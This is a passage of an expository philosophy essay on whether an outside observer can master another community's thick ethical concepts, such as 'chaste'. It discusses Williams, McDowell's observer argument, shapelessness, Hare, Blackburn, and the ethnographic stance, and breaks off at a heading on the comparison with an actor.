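# Whether an outside observer can master another community's thick ethical concepts

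## Thick ethical concepts and what it takes to master one

A thick ethical concept both describes and evaluates. Cruel, generous, treacherous and chaste are standard examples. Someone who calls an act selfish normally counts it as bad in some way, and also tells the listener that the agent put his own interests well ahead of other people's. Philosophers contrast thick concepts with thin ones like good, wrong and ought, which are general and evaluative but have little descriptive content. A listener who hears only that an act was wrong does not know whether it was a theft or a broken promise.

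Many thick concepts belong to one community's way of life, but outsiders often encounter them. A historian reads about honour among duellists, or an atheist grows up among people who talk of sin. Either may learn to use the vocabulary fairly well without accepting the values behind it. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person has mastered the concept, partly because "mastery" can mean several things.

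### Williams's two marks

The label comes from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He seems to have adapted it from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's phrase "thick description", but the distinction is older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* notes that R. M. Hare had already separated "primarily" from "secondarily" evaluative words in 1952, with much the same examples on each side.

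Williams held that thick concepts are both "action-guiding" and "world-guided". They are action-guiding because when one applies, it often gives someone a reason to do something, though other reasons may outweigh it. A woman who learns that staying silent at a meeting would be cowardly has a reason to speak. They are world-guided because the facts determine whether someone has applied them correctly. If she stayed silent because she had lost her voice, her silence was not cowardly. People who have a thick concept often agree about a new case without discussion, and Williams thought the facts could control a concept's use even if some disagreement about marginal cases persisted.

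The two marks are only rough. A moral realist, who believes that there are facts about right and wrong, will say that thin concepts are world-guided too. Williams himself held that one must understand a thick concept's evaluative point to trace where it applies. Scanlon (2003) argued in *Thickness and Theory* that, if so, world-guidedness alone does not guarantee objectivity, because the values that shape the concept also guide its use. He proposed that thickness is mainly a matter of how rich an evaluative perspective a concept involves, and that the greater empirical content follows from this. On this view, an outsider mostly has to learn a way of valuing things, whereas if empirical content came first, she might hope to pick up the concept by watching carefully what people apply it to.

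### Words, concepts and outlooks

A concept is roughly what a word means, but speakers of different languages can express one concept with different words, and the evaluation a word conveys can change over time. FitzGerald and Goldie, in *Thick concepts and their role in moral psychology*, repeat Simon Blackburn's example of "ambitious", which was a term of criticism in England until the commercial class of the seventeenth century turned it into praise. It is unclear whether this change gave an old concept a new valuation or attached the old word to a new concept.

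It also matters whether a speaker uses a word to talk about the world or only mentions it, which is to talk about the word itself. Williams imagined a school whose pupils have their own slang names for its buildings, such as "Weeds", which only members of the school may properly use. An outsider who says in her own voice that Robertson is at Weeds is passing herself off as a member. She can still quote a pupil, Smith, who said so, and add that what Smith said is true. She also has an ordinary name for the building. With a thick concept, she usually has no term of her own that covers exactly the same things and doesn't depend on the interest behind the local term, so she falls back on phrases like "what they call chaste". Williams took her intelligent use of such a phrase to show that she understands how the locals use their term, although she cannot use it herself.

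An outside observer lacks the community's evaluative outlook, meaning the values, concerns and feelings that make using a thick concept worthwhile to its members. The point of a concept is what using it does for people with that outlook. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, praising people as industrious seems to need something like the Protestant work ethic behind it, and without that one may wonder why anyone would bother. An insider uses the concept and shares the outlook, while an outsider does not share it, wherever she lives. A woman who grew up in a village but finds its sexual morality absurd is an outsider to the concept "chaste", while an immigrant who has taken that morality to heart is an insider. Being an outsider need not be a failing, since, as Scanlon observed, there are many thick concepts one would not want to use, racist ones being the obvious case.

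A concept's extension is everything, actual and possible, to which it correctly applies. The extension of "chaste" includes people nobody has yet discussed and situations that have not yet arisen.

### Six things that mastery could mean

Suppose an outsider settles in a village where people use the word "chaste" in earnest. They praise young people for being chaste and consider chastity when arranging marriages. After some years, her neighbours say she has mastered the concept. They could mean any of the following.

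1. She sorts familiar cases as insiders do. She puts the courting couple who never meet without a chaperone on one side, and the married man who visits his neighbour's wife at night on the other. A good memory for village talk would be enough.
2. She projects the concept, which means that she applies it correctly to cases unlike those from which she learned it. The village gets telephones, and an engaged girl talks to her fiancé alone every evening. A nurse has to wash a male patient. No earlier verdict covers either case.
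3. She recognises insiders' mistakes and follows their disputes. When a boy calls a wife unchaste for having six children, she sees why the adults laugh. When they argue about a widow who remarried within the year, she can tell which considerations will carry weight with them.
4. She can explain why the concept matters to them. Perhaps they think that the body belongs to God, or perhaps families need to be sure of their descent.
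5. She asserts in her own voice that it applies. She says "the nurse is chaste", with no "as they would put it" and no audible quotation marks.
6. She is moved by its applying. She admires the chaste, would be ashamed of a lapse of her own, and treats the fact that something would be unchaste as a reason against doing it.

The abilities to sort, to project and to spot mistakes all concern a thick concept's extension. Explaining concerns its point, and a person who asserts or is moved has committed herself in some way. Sorting and projecting are easy to confuse, because someone who remembers many verdicts looks like someone who can project until a really new case comes up. Philosophers who write about "mastering the extension" of a thick concept generally require projecting, the more demanding ability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John McDowell meant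 by it the ability to apply the word correctly in novel cases and to recognise errors in one's own use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* uses "chaste" to test whether someone who does not understand the sexual mores behind the word could predict what insiders will call chaste next.

FitzGerald and Goldie collected several everyday cases in which a person has some of the six and not others. People in rural Catalonia, for example, call weekend visitors from Barcelona who don't respect the land *pixapins*, literally people who urinate on pine trees. They say it with contempt and resentment, but an anthropologist can learn to apply the word correctly without feeling either. FitzGerald and Goldie present this as a real case but mention no visitors whose classification was difficult or disputed, so it is better evidence that the feelings can be missing than that projection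 is possible without them.

Conversely, a person can be moved by a concept that he would not say applies. Suppose a man brought up in a strict sect learned as a child that going to the theatre is sinful. He now rejects that judgment completely, but he cannot help feeling sinful when he takes his seat.

Their third case, a classroom incident that Hare discussed, is harder to interpret. A boy spits in his neighbour's face, the teacher calls it rude, and the boy later tells his victim with a grin, "I will grant you that; it was rude." FitzGerald and Goldie say that he fully understands "rude" and chooses to reverse its valuation. If so, he asserts that the concept applies and is moved in the wrong direction. But the grin could also mean that he is only mentioning the word, and granting that the act was what teachers call rude. It would be just as unclear whether an outsider who told her hosts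 "yes, that was unchaste" was using their concept or only mentioning their word.

Someone can feel nothing on a given occasion and still be an insider. FitzGerald and Goldie describe an arbitrator who finds that one party's conduct was offensive to the other's religion. Her job requires her to stay cool, but her judgment is still sincere. Being moved should therefore mean being generally ready to respond, though duty or tiredness can suspend that readiness. FitzGerald and Goldie also regard all these cases as variations on a paradigm in which a person judges, feels accordingly and is disposed to act. They think the variations could not exist without the paradigm. Their view allows that one anthropologist could apply *pixapins* coolly, but it suggests that she depends on country people who don't apply it coolly, and that a whole community that did would be much stranger.

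### Partial grasp and deference

Whether the anthropologist has the Catalans' concept depends on what having a concept is, and philosophers have no agreed theory of that. In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) gave an influential argument against the intuitive view that a person has a concept when she understands it, and that someone who badly misunderstands it must be thinking of something else.

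Burge first imagined a patient who has many mostly true beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it makes joints stiff. The patient also believes that it has spread to his thigh, but he gives up this belief when his doctor tells him that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. Burge then kept the patient's whole physical history the same, including the words he hears and utters, but changed the community around him so that doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. He concluded that the patient in this second community probably has no beliefs about arthritis, because none of the words he knows means arthritis and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. The two patients are physically the same but think different thoughts, so what a person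 thinks depends partly on the people around him. The first patient has thoughts about arthritis even though he understands it incompletely.

Some critics replied that the patient has a private concept that fits his own understanding and covers conditions in the thigh. *Incorrect understanding and concept possession* (2004) answers on Burge's behalf that no such concept would fit his understanding, since he takes that understanding to be only partial. Many philosophers conclude that a person can have a concept by deferring to people who know better about what the word covers.

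If deference is enough for having a concept, an outsider can have the concept chaste almost at once. She hears the word on her first day, asks which of the villagers are chaste, and has thoughts about chastity from then on, though she cannot yet judge any case by herself. But her deference may differ from the patient's. He drops his belief because he takes the doctor's standard to be the standard for his own word. She may accept the villagers' authority only over what *they* call chaste, in which case she defers about a word she is mentioning rather than using. Either way, having thoughts with a concept requires little, and those who doubt that outsiders can master thick concepts can accept that outsiders have such thoughts.

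In *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*, Greenberg (2007) distinguished having thoughts that involve a concept from mastering the concept, and argued that deference to experts cannot fully explain how people do the first without the second. Newton had thoughts about mathematical limits, often correct ones, when arguably nobody fully grasped the concept, so he had no expert to defer to. Greenberg suggested that thick ethical concepts provide another case. On a plausible view, he wrote, a person has mastered cruelty or treachery only if, on judging an act cruel or treacherous, he is disposed to judge also that there is some reason not to do it. Yet we readily say that a person who sees no such reason believes the act was cruel. He is not deferring to anyone, since he knows what other people think and disagrees with them. Greenberg held that whole communities could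 be in this position.

On that view of mastery, the outsider in the village fails however well she projects the concept to new cases, because "it would be unchaste" gives her no reason for anything. One could object that Greenberg sets the conditions too high. He replied to objections of this kind that mastery must at least include a tacit appreciation of what distinguishes the concept from every other. But a good outsider may well be able to tell chaste from both celibate and modest in any case the villagers put to her. Whether she has still missed something depends on whether taking chastity as a reason is part of what makes the concept the one it is, or only usually accompanies having it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests testing this by looking at people who lose their traditional convictions. If they can keep the old concept but stop using it because it no longer fits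 their lives, then its evaluative point was not part of what made it that concept.

Someone can know exactly how others use a word without sharing their beliefs. Burge described a thinker who knows full well how people use "sofa" but comes to believe that sofas are really religious artefacts or works of art. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* describes this as odd theorising by someone who fully grasps the concept. Greenberg thinks the thinker has arguably lost his mastery of it. If philosophers disagree about what it takes to master "sofa", we should not expect a general theory of concepts alone to produce agreement about "chaste".

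It is better, then, to ask of each of the six abilities whether a person can have it without sharing the outlook behind a thick concept. Do the abilities she can have amount to a grasp of the concept, even if she never asserts in her own voice that it applies and would not be moved if it did?

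## McDowell's observer, who records usage without sympathy

Most of the dispute about outsiders concerns projection, which is predicting how a community will apply a concept to new cases. It began with McDowell's *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), which imagines a fairly close-knit moral community with its own conception of some virtue. Its members admire the acts they see as falling under that conception and try to act likewise. An observer wants to predict which acts they will apply their word for the virtue to next, but he neither shares their admiration nor tries to understand it. McDowell saw no difficulty in the observer's not sharing the admiration, but he doubted that the observer could always succeed "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration" (quoted in Blomberg 2007, *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*).

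McDowell used the observer to test a theory about value. As Blomberg points out, he did not claim that anyone is ever in the observer's position. Real ethnographers ask people why they admire what they admire.

### The argument in steps

The theory is non-cognitivism, which holds that evaluative judgments express attitudes such as approval rather than beliefs about how things are. A non-cognitivist still has to explain why "courageous" seems to describe people. Hare answered that the word both picks out a kind of conduct that anyone could identify, whether or not they approve of it, and expresses approval of that conduct. McDowell called this "disentangling". It divides the ability to use a value word into sensitivity to a feature that is there whatever anyone values, and a tendency to take some attitude towards it. If this is right, the observer ought to be able to detect the feature without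 sharing the attitude.

Without its technical terms, Blomberg's reconstruction of the argument comes to this ("neutral" means non-evaluative):

1. If a neutral description fixes the extension of a thick concept, the observer could in principle master that extension.
2. There is at least one thick concept that people apply by a real standard and whose extension the observer could not master, even in principle.
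3. So no neutral description fixes the extension of that concept.
4. If non-cognitivism is true, people apply a concept by a real standard only where a neutral description fixes its extension.
5. So non-cognitivism is false.

Step 1 assumes that if such a description exists, the observer could find it. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, notes that a neutral pattern might run through all the cases and still be too hard to spot directly. The words "in principle" address this by giving the observer as much time and as many examples as he likes. McDowell's use of Wittgenstein's discussion of rules creates another difficulty. On one reading of that discussion, past use never settles how a word applies next. If that is right, the observer has no guarantee about the next case even when a word has always tracked a single neutral kind, and step 1 looks false. Blomberg thinks the argument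 works better without Wittgenstein.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. This step needs to hold for only one concept, but the observer must fail because he does not understand the villagers' concerns, rather than because he lacks examples or vocabulary. Mastering a concept's extension also takes more than predicting what people will say. If a false rumour leads the whole village to call a woman unchaste, an observer who foresees this has predicted the villagers correctly but got the extension wrong. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen therefore charitably reads the argument as concerning cases where the insiders have the extension right. The support for step 2 is an intuition about an imaginary person, and people who do not share it will want further argument.

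In step 4, McDowell claims that if no neutral kind guides the use of moral terms, non-cognitivists have to treat moral talk as "a kind of sounding off", more like a groan than a judgment. A few non-cognitivists accepted roughly that view, including A. J. Ayer, who called moral concepts pseudo-concepts. Most later ones want to allow that moral judgments can be consistent or inconsistent, and open to argument.

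### Twelve acts and two rules

Suppose the observer settles in a village where people use "chaste" in earnest. Over a year he records twelve acts, along with who is married to whom and what the neighbours call each act.

The villagers call six of the acts unchaste. A married man spends the night with his neighbour's wife. An engaged couple kiss in a barn. A widow and her lodger hold hands in her shuttered kitchen. A shepherd and a dairymaid share a blanket on an empty hill. A tailor strokes a customer's neck when no one else is in the shop, and a soldier embraces an old sweetheart in the disused mill.

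The community calls the other six cases chaste. A couple court for two years without touching, always with the woman's aunt in the room. A man waits in the street until his fiancée's brother comes home. A boy leaves the milk at a widow's gate rather than carry it in, a girl turns down a dance, a widower talks to his housekeeper only in front of her sisters, and a husband and wife sleep only with each other.

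Two neutral rules fit the whole list. The seclusion rule is that an act is unchaste when a man and a woman who are not married to each other are together where nobody can see them. The touch rule is that an act is unchaste when such a man and woman touch.

Then a man drags a drowning woman out of the river and breathes into her mouth while half the village looks on. This is unchaste by the touch rule but not by the seclusion rule, and the observer can't tell from the twelve acts which rule to trust. The villagers see nothing unchaste in it, so he drops the touch rule. That winter, snow traps two strangers in a hut overnight. They sleep at opposite ends, and the village praises them as chaste, so he adds an exception to the seclusion rule for emergencies. A month later another couple get snowed in, having set out because they saw the weather coming. The neighbours are scandalised, and he adds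 an exception to that exception for people who get stranded on purpose.

A visitor who had asked what the villagers were worried about might have got all three cases right the first time. But the example proves less than it may seem to, because any finite list of cases fits more than one rule, whether the word is "square" or "chaste". The observer's third rule is better than his first, and perhaps his thirtieth would be right. McDowell needs the claim that no neutral rule exists for the observer to find.

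### Shapelessness

Simon Blackburn gave the name "shapelessness" to the claim that no non-evaluative feature unites the things that fall under an evaluative concept. Chaste acts, for example, are united by being chaste, but someone with no sense of what counts as chaste would see only a collection of unrelated acts.

Väyrynen distinguishes shapelessness from the more modest claim, easily confused with it, that nobody can define thick words in neutral terms. The modest claim is about meaning, and says that no neutral description is part of what "cruel" means. Shapelessness is about extension, the set of things a word applies to, and it rules out even a neutral common feature that people might discover by investigation. The meaning of "water" doesn't include anything about hydrogen, and people used the word competently for centuries before anyone had heard of hydrogen. Yet all water is H2O,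 so water has a neutral shape that isn't part of the word's meaning. A moral theory could make a similar claim. A hedonist can say that goodness has a neutral shape because all and only pleasant things are good in themselves, and that this is a substantial discovery rather than a consequence of what "good" means.

So our failure to define "cruel" does not establish that cruelty is shapeless. Väyrynen quotes Margaret Little's list of cruel acts: kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person, forgetting to invite someone to a party. A spinal tap hurts more than any of these but need not be cruel. In Simon Kirchin's example, refusing chocolate to a small child who badly wants it may be cruel, or it may be kind if the refusal is for the sake of her teeth. If somebody has just hurt her feelings, though, it may be kinder to share. These examples make it hard to believe in a simple neutral rule, but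 they don't rule out a complicated one.

McDowell aimed to remove what he saw as a prejudice against shapelessness, and did not claim to prove the thesis. Most philosophers accept that the evaluative supervenes on the non-evaluative, meaning that two acts cannot differ in value without differing in some other way. This does not imply that a neutral pattern lies behind every evaluative word. Supervenience only requires that a perfect duplicate of a chaste act also be chaste, so the courting couple, the boy with the milk and the strangers in the hut need not have anything neutral in common. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature. The strongest conclusion he has seen defended is Kirchin's, that shapelessness is true for all we know, and Väyrynen remarks that it is equally false for all we know.

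Roberts argues that shapelessness would at least explain the observer's failure, because there would be no neutral pattern for him to find. That is a reason to believe in shapelessness only for someone who already agrees that the observer fails.

Väyrynen also doubts that this resistance to independent description has much to do with value. It may be impossible to say what painful things have in common without using the concept of pain, and "painful" is not an evaluative word. Philosophers have notoriously struggled to analyse even "horse" and "red". Biologists seem to face a similar difficulty in classifying anatomical structures, because a structure can keep its role in development when the genes and molecules underlying it change. If he is right, thick concepts are not unusual in this respect. People learn "horse" from examples although nobody can give them an independent description of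 what horses share, so the lack of such a description for "chaste" would not by itself show that the observer cannot learn it from examples.

### Hare's two ways to a neutral concept

Hare thought the observer could succeed. In a passage from 1997 that Blomberg quotes, he imagined being a "hard-bitten person" who can recognise the qualities that people call kind but does not esteem them. He saw no difficulty in predicting that people who esteem these qualities will also esteem slightly different ones in a newcomer, and will call the newcomer kind. "I only have to be confident that they will", he wrote.

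Blomberg concludes that Hare misunderstood the argument. Hare assumes that the qualities people call kind are neutral ones, which is the point at issue. He also defends himself against a charge that McDowell never made, that the observer must share the esteem. The words "very like" are another problem. The kiss of life by the river is physically very like the kiss in the barn, but its purpose is very like that of pulling a cow out of a ditch. To tell which likeness will count with the villagers, it helps a good deal to know what they care about. The hard-bitten person presumably knows this, having lived among people who value kindness and found it overrated. Because he understands the outlook he rejects, his success would not show that McDowell's observer could do as well.

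Hare also described a way to isolate the neutral concept directly. Saying "chaste" in a flat voice, or putting it in scare quotes, removes the approval. This should leave a purely descriptive concept with the same extension, just as removing the contempt from a slur for Germans leaves "German". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this concept "des-chaste". An observer with this concept could follow the villagers' usage from case to case without having to consider their sexual morality.

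Hare had a theoretical reason to expect every thick word to have such a twin. He held that evaluations are universalizable, meaning that if I call an act good because it has certain neutral features, I am logically committed to calling any other act with those features good. On this view, someone who uses "tactful" consistently is following a rule about neutral features, and the twin is a word for those features.

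One may object that only a speaker who has already learned "chaste" can mute it, and she is not an outsider. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that somebody might also learn des-chaste in another way, without ever meeting the villagers or their values. That is possible if des-chaste really is neutral, but muting does not show that it is. A lapsed villager who says "chaste" in a flat voice has withdrawn her approval, but she may still be relying on her knowledge of what her mother would have minded. She would then apply the word correctly because she understands the outlook. The slur is a poor guide here because anyone can find out who is German without knowing why some people despise Germans.

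Blomberg calls the result a stand-off between intuitions, but he puts the burden of proof on Hare, because Hare has to hold that every thick concept has a neutral counterpart, while his opponents need only one counterexample.

### Learning from finitely many examples

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argued for a neutral pattern without relying on intuitions about the observer. They noted how closely moral judgment follows neutral information. For example, if we hear that someone broke a promise, we think he acted wrongly. If we then hear that he had to break it to save a life, we change our minds. If we later learn that many more people died because he broke it, we return to our first opinion.

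Their case against shapelessness turns on how people learn words. A child hears adults call a few dozen acts cruel, and soon she applies the word to acts unlike any of those, much as adults do. If cruel acts had nothing neutral in common, a neutral description of them would be an arbitrary list, and nobody could work out the next item from the first few dozen. Since children do learn the word, there must be a pattern, even if no one can state it. It does not obviously help to reply that the acts share their cruelty, because the child has to recognise cruelty by something, and all she has to go on is who did what to whom. In *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, Tsu presents as a platitude the underlying principle that predication supervenes on nature, meaning that whether a word applies to a thing depends on what the thing is like. Tsu offers a limited defence of shapelessness against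 their charge that it violates this platitude.

The usual answer is that people can learn a shapeless concept from finitely many examples, provided they share enough responses with their teachers. A child hears "funny" applied to a pun, a man falling off a ladder and an aunt's impression of the vicar. She can then apply the word to new cases because they make her laugh, and they make her laugh because she is built and brought up much like the people who taught her. McDowell thought that something similar happens even in arithmetic, where a pupil who continues a series of numbers relies on inclinations she acquired in being taught.

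Jackson, Pettit and Smith could answer that "makes people like us laugh" is a neutral description that supplies the pattern they asked for. But not all laughter counts, since people laugh from nerves and fail to laugh at good jokes when they are tired. The description has to pick out the responses of people who are responding as they should, and "as they should" is not neutral. Väyrynen points out more generally that tying a concept to human responses yields shapelessness only if one cannot describe the relevant responses and conditions in neutral terms. Whether one can is an open question, and the answer may differ for "funny" and "chaste".

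Jonathan Dancy, whom Blomberg cites, gave another answer. To show that a natural creature could master a shapeless concept, he appealed to connectionist models of the mind, which learn to classify by adjusting many weighted links and never formulate a rule, and to theories on which people sort things by their resemblance to typical cases. This appeal may also support the view that an outside observer can master the concept, because a network that learned "chaste" from neutral descriptions alone would look much like an observer who had done so.

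Even if the argument from learning is sound, it shows only that a neutral pattern exists, which is less than Hare wants. The child may be able to follow the pattern only because certain acts shock her. If so, an observer who is not shocked, and does not ask what shocks other people, could still miss it.

### Blackburn on doing without a pattern

Blackburn, a non-cognitivist, was willing to accept that the observer might fail. He wrote that there is no reason in advance to expect a single neutral feature behind our reactions. He disputes step 4, the claim that a non-cognitivist needs such a feature if moral talk is to be more than sounding off. He thinks consistency requires less. It should worry us if we react differently to two cases and cannot point to any difference between them. If the villagers condemn one snowbound couple and praise another, they ought to be able to say why. But they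 can do this case by case, even if the things they praise are not all of one neutral kind. Similarly, we can argue about whether a joke is funny even though the things that amuse us are not all of one kind.

He also gave an example in which an attitude helps determine whom a word applies to. Suppose people who despise the fat say "fat" with a particular sneer. They may refuse to say it of Pavarotti, though he was large, because he was so magnificent in other ways. An observer who went by weight alone would wrongly apply the word to him, even though the sneered word still consists of an ordinary description and an attitude. Roberts points out that the example works only if no rule captures what exempts people. If a rule did, one could add it to "fat" and get a neutral equivalent.

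Blackburn did not think shapeless thick concepts were common. His clearest examples were "funny", "gross" and "divine". He took "cruel" and "courageous" to have a shape, partly because a community could teach such concepts more easily, and partly because we need to know roughly what sort of conduct we are recommending. Blomberg thinks this gives non-cognitivists a reply that others had overlooked. They could say that the concepts that matter for moral argument all have neutral shapes, and that the shapeless ones really are a way of sounding off.

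As a defence of non-cognitivism, this seems to work. It does nothing for the observer, whose failure with at least some words Blackburn accepts.

### Splitting the concept and keeping the failure

Many writers need only the first three steps of the argument, because they use it to conclude that a thick concept is an indissoluble blend, which nobody can analyse into a description and a thin evaluation such as "good". In *From thick to thin*, Elstein and Hurka (2009) grant that we cannot determine the extension of an interesting thick concept without making some evaluations, but they deny that the blend conclusion follows. It would follow only if every analysis had to contain a description that fixes the extension by itself, and they offer two patterns of analysis without such a description.

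In one pattern, the description is incomplete. To call a distribution just, they suggest, is to say that it is good and that it has certain properties as a distribution that make any distribution with them good. The concept does not specify those properties. An egalitarian thinks that equal shares have them, and someone else thinks that shares in proportion to merit do, so they disagree about justice while using the same concept. An observer who knows only that the word concerns distributions cannot tell which ones a community will call just until he finds out what it thinks makes distributions good. One could treat "chaste" in the same way. It would mean that an act is good and that it has certain unspecified features, all to do with sexual restraint, that make any act with them good. The observer in the village can work out from his notebook that the word concerns sexual restraint, but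 he does not know which kinds of restraint the villagers think worth having, or why the hut counts when the mill does not.

Dancy objected to Allan Gibbard's earlier proposal of this sort, saying he could not understand the idea of "not enough" descriptive meaning, since any description determines some extension. Elstein and Hurka agree, but reply that the descriptive part of "just" picks out all distributions, while "just" applies to only some of them.

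Their other pattern, meant for virtues and vices, places a second evaluation inside the description. A courageous act is good, and it involves accepting harm or risk for the sake of goods that outweigh the harm. The Spartans who died at Thermopylae were courageous because saving Greek civilisation was worth their deaths. A man who dies rather than hand a robber a nickel is foolhardy. Nobody can tell courage from foolhardiness without a view of how much different goals are worth. If a woman ruins her career in a purely symbolic protest, people will think her courageous or foolhardy depending on whether they value such gestures in themselves.

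An opponent might accept this form of analysis but deny that the "good" inside it is independent. Perhaps one must judge whether sticking to a goal would show integrity before one can tell whether the goal is good in the relevant way. Elstein and Hurka find this hard to believe, because someone could then know that a goal was worth dying for and still have to find out whether it was worth sticking to. Opponents may also insist that further evaluations, which no analysis captures, come between the parts and the whole. Elstein and Hurka ask what these evaluations are and what reason there is to believe in them.

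Elstein and Hurka accept universalizability, and so hold that some property is always present when the concept applies and absent when it does not, although the concept does not specify it. Roberts observes that on such a view the observer might, in principle, hit on the right neutral properties, though he is very unlikely to. Elstein and Hurka can therefore explain why he fails in practice, but they cannot agree with McDowell that he must fail. Stephan Burton's analysis keeps the claim that he must. On Burton's view, to call an act courageous is roughly to say that it is good because of the particular way the agent stood firm in serious danger. Whether standing firm is good on a given occasion depends on the circumstances, in ways that no rule sums up. The concept still divides into a description and an evaluation, but the observer has no neutral pattern to find. McDowell's argument therefore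 defeats only those analyses, such as Hare's, on which the neutral part has the same extension as the whole concept.

### Which outsider the argument excludes

McDowell was not particularly concerned with thick concepts. Roberts notes that McDowell never distinguished thick concepts from thin ones, and that his targets included accounts of "good" and "ought". But the observer seemed most relevant to real outsiders in the case of thick concepts, and later versions of the argument often make the observer more like those outsiders than McDowell did. In some versions, the observer fails because he does not share the insiders' evaluative point of view. That would exclude the atheist who talks competently about sin, and any anthropologist who did not adopt the community's values. McDowell's version excludes neither of them, since he said explicitly that not sharing the insiders' admiration need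 not be a difficulty.

The examples also do not support the stronger version. The observer in the village went wrong over the river and the hut because he did not know what people feared. A visitor who had found that out could have predicted all three verdicts while thinking the whole practice absurd. Elstein and Hurka's analyses do not support the stronger version either. They distinguish the extension that speakers intend, which depends on what those speakers believe to be good, from the actual extension, which depends on what is good. To follow the villagers' intended usage, a visitor has to know what they value, but she can know that without valuing it herself.

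If the argument is sound, an observer who does not understand the outlook behind a concept cannot master the concept. The argument leaves open whether someone who understands the outlook without accepting it could do so. Williams's ethnographer, who grasps the point of a concept in imagination, is such a person. Blomberg thinks that McDowell's side needs to explain what the ethnographer does, which is supposed to be more than acquiring a neutral equivalent of the villagers' concept but less than adopting their values. It is not clear what that would involve.

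## Williams's ethnographer, who understands values without holding them

Williams thought that an outsider could, if she used her imagination, succeed where McDowell's observer fails. In 1985 he warned against assuming that we could follow a concept without sharing the perspective that gives it its point, but he added that an insightful observer can learn to anticipate its use "without actually sharing the values" behind it. These remarks are consistent if someone can take up a perspective in imagination without adopting its values.

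Such an observer can report what people say, predict what they will say next, and even join in when they discuss a hard case, but the concept "may not really be his". Williams compared this to an observer's grasp of concepts from religion and witchcraft. A visitor who doesn't believe in witches can follow a quarrel about who bewitched a cow, and may even point out that the suspect was away that week. The comparison is imperfect because she rejects witchcraft on the grounds that spells don't harm cows, but she may be unable to identify any false belief in people who value chastity. Williams found it very plausible that some real concepts demand this much imagination of an observer. He didn't try to prove it, and thought his argument needed little more than the possibility.

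In *Williams's Debt to Wittgenstein*, Queloz and Krishnan trace the idea to a class that Philippa Foot, Iris Murdoch and Basil Mitchell taught at Oxford in 1954. Wittgenstein had held that a use of language normally has a point, but would lose it if certain facts about people's concerns and the world they live in changed enough. Williams complained that the Oxford philosophers of his student days collected fine distinctions without thinking enough about why anybody needed them. An ethnographer who did the same with "chaste" and "modest" could define both words without understanding why the villagers kept them both.

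### From words to reasons

Replying in 1986 to Blackburn's review of his book, Williams called the observer's position the ethnographic stance. Someone who takes this stance understands another people's ethical concepts from the inside, including how those concepts affect the way that people describes and explains things. She also knows that there are alternatives to those concepts. Williams thought philosophers tended to do justice to only one of these points, with Wittgenstein's followers attending to the inside view and prescriptivists such as Hare to the alternatives.

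In *Ethics, a matter of style?*, his introduction to the French edition of 1990, Williams (2021) pressed the point against the Wittgensteinians, who hold that understanding a word rests in the end on how "we" go on. In arithmetic, "we" can be everyone who understands arithmetic, but with thick concepts it is harder to say who "we" are. If the word means all humanity, it is hard to explain why some people live by concepts that others find strange or repellent. If it means a real community, the Wittgensteinians have to explain how outsiders can understand that community's concepts and still reject them. Williams thought that to some extent outsiders clearly can, and he called the possibility of the ethnographic stance "a basic datum for moral philosophy". He treated it as something theories have to accommodate, and gave no argument to answer someone who doubts that outsiders ever manage this.

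Williams later extended the idea from words to reasons. Queloz (2024) collects the relevant passages in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*. The observer Williams described in 1985 anticipates where people will apply a word. The later ethnographer can also think as her hosts do, go through their deliberations in her own person, and respond appropriately to events, although "at the end of the line" the thoughts are not hers. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams called this identification "temporary and, as it were, feigned". He also came to see it as an ordinary, basic way of making sense of other people. A good adviser who sincerely begins "if I were you" is doing something similar.

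### How a visitor imagines her way in

A visitor who wants to do what Williams describes in the village where people use "chaste" in earnest starts by finding out what moves them. Williams counted desires, loyalties, projects, habits of evaluation and patterns of emotional reaction as motivations. As Queloz points out, the visitor needs a much more explicit account of these than the villagers do, because a villager's own concerns already shape what he notices. A mother sees at once that the barn door is shut, but the visitor has to learn that a shut door matters, and to whom. Williams insisted that this takes a good deal of knowledge about the people being studied, not telepathy.

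After some months she works out that the villagers worry less about touching or seclusion than about people who go looking for an opportunity. That explains their opposite verdicts on the two snowbound couples. She also learns that a girl's lapse shames her brothers.

She could already use this to make predictions. She might reason that the villagers dislike it when people seek out opportunities, that this couple sought one out, and that the villagers will therefore disapprove. But no villager reasons that way. Queloz stresses that a person's motivations can show in his thinking without being something he thinks about. Someone who believes that every human being deserves equal consideration does not need the further premise that he desires equality. His desire shows in the fact that the belief moves him.

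The man in the village waits in the street because he thinks his fiancée's brother is not home yet. He probably doesn't think about chastity or how much he values it. To reason as he does, the visitor has to treat the brother's absence as a reason not to go in while she imagines herself in his place. If she imagines him thinking "I must protect my chastity", she has turned him into a prig. Williams used the term "moral self-indulgence" for acting mainly on the thought of one's own virtue, which he distinguished from having the virtue.

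Then a courting couple, the first in the village who can both write, begin to exchange letters. No earlier case is much like this one, because the two are never in the same place and so are neither secluded nor touching. The visitor imagines being the girl's mother and finding a bundle of letters in a drawer. She realises she would want to know how they got into the house. If the brother carried them, there is little to worry about, however ardent they are. If the girl fetched them from under a loose stone in the wall, she has been finding ways to be alone with the young man, if only in writing. So the visitor expects the villagers not to mind the letters the brother carried and to call the hidden ones unchaste. If they mind ardent letters however they were delivered, she has misunderstood what concerns them and must try again.

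When the ethnographer goes home, she writes to a married colleague without wondering who will carry the letter. She learned from "That would be unchaste" what a villager had reason to avoid, but she never took it as guidance for herself. Some of the villagers' feelings may stay with her. After two years in the village, she might be uneasy when a man shuts his office door behind her. As long as she regards this unease as a leftover she would be glad to lose, it gives her no reason to do anything. But if she begins to leave doors open because that seems to her the decent thing to do, she is no longer feigning identification with the villagers' values, though it would be hard to say exactly when that changed.

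### The comparison with an actor

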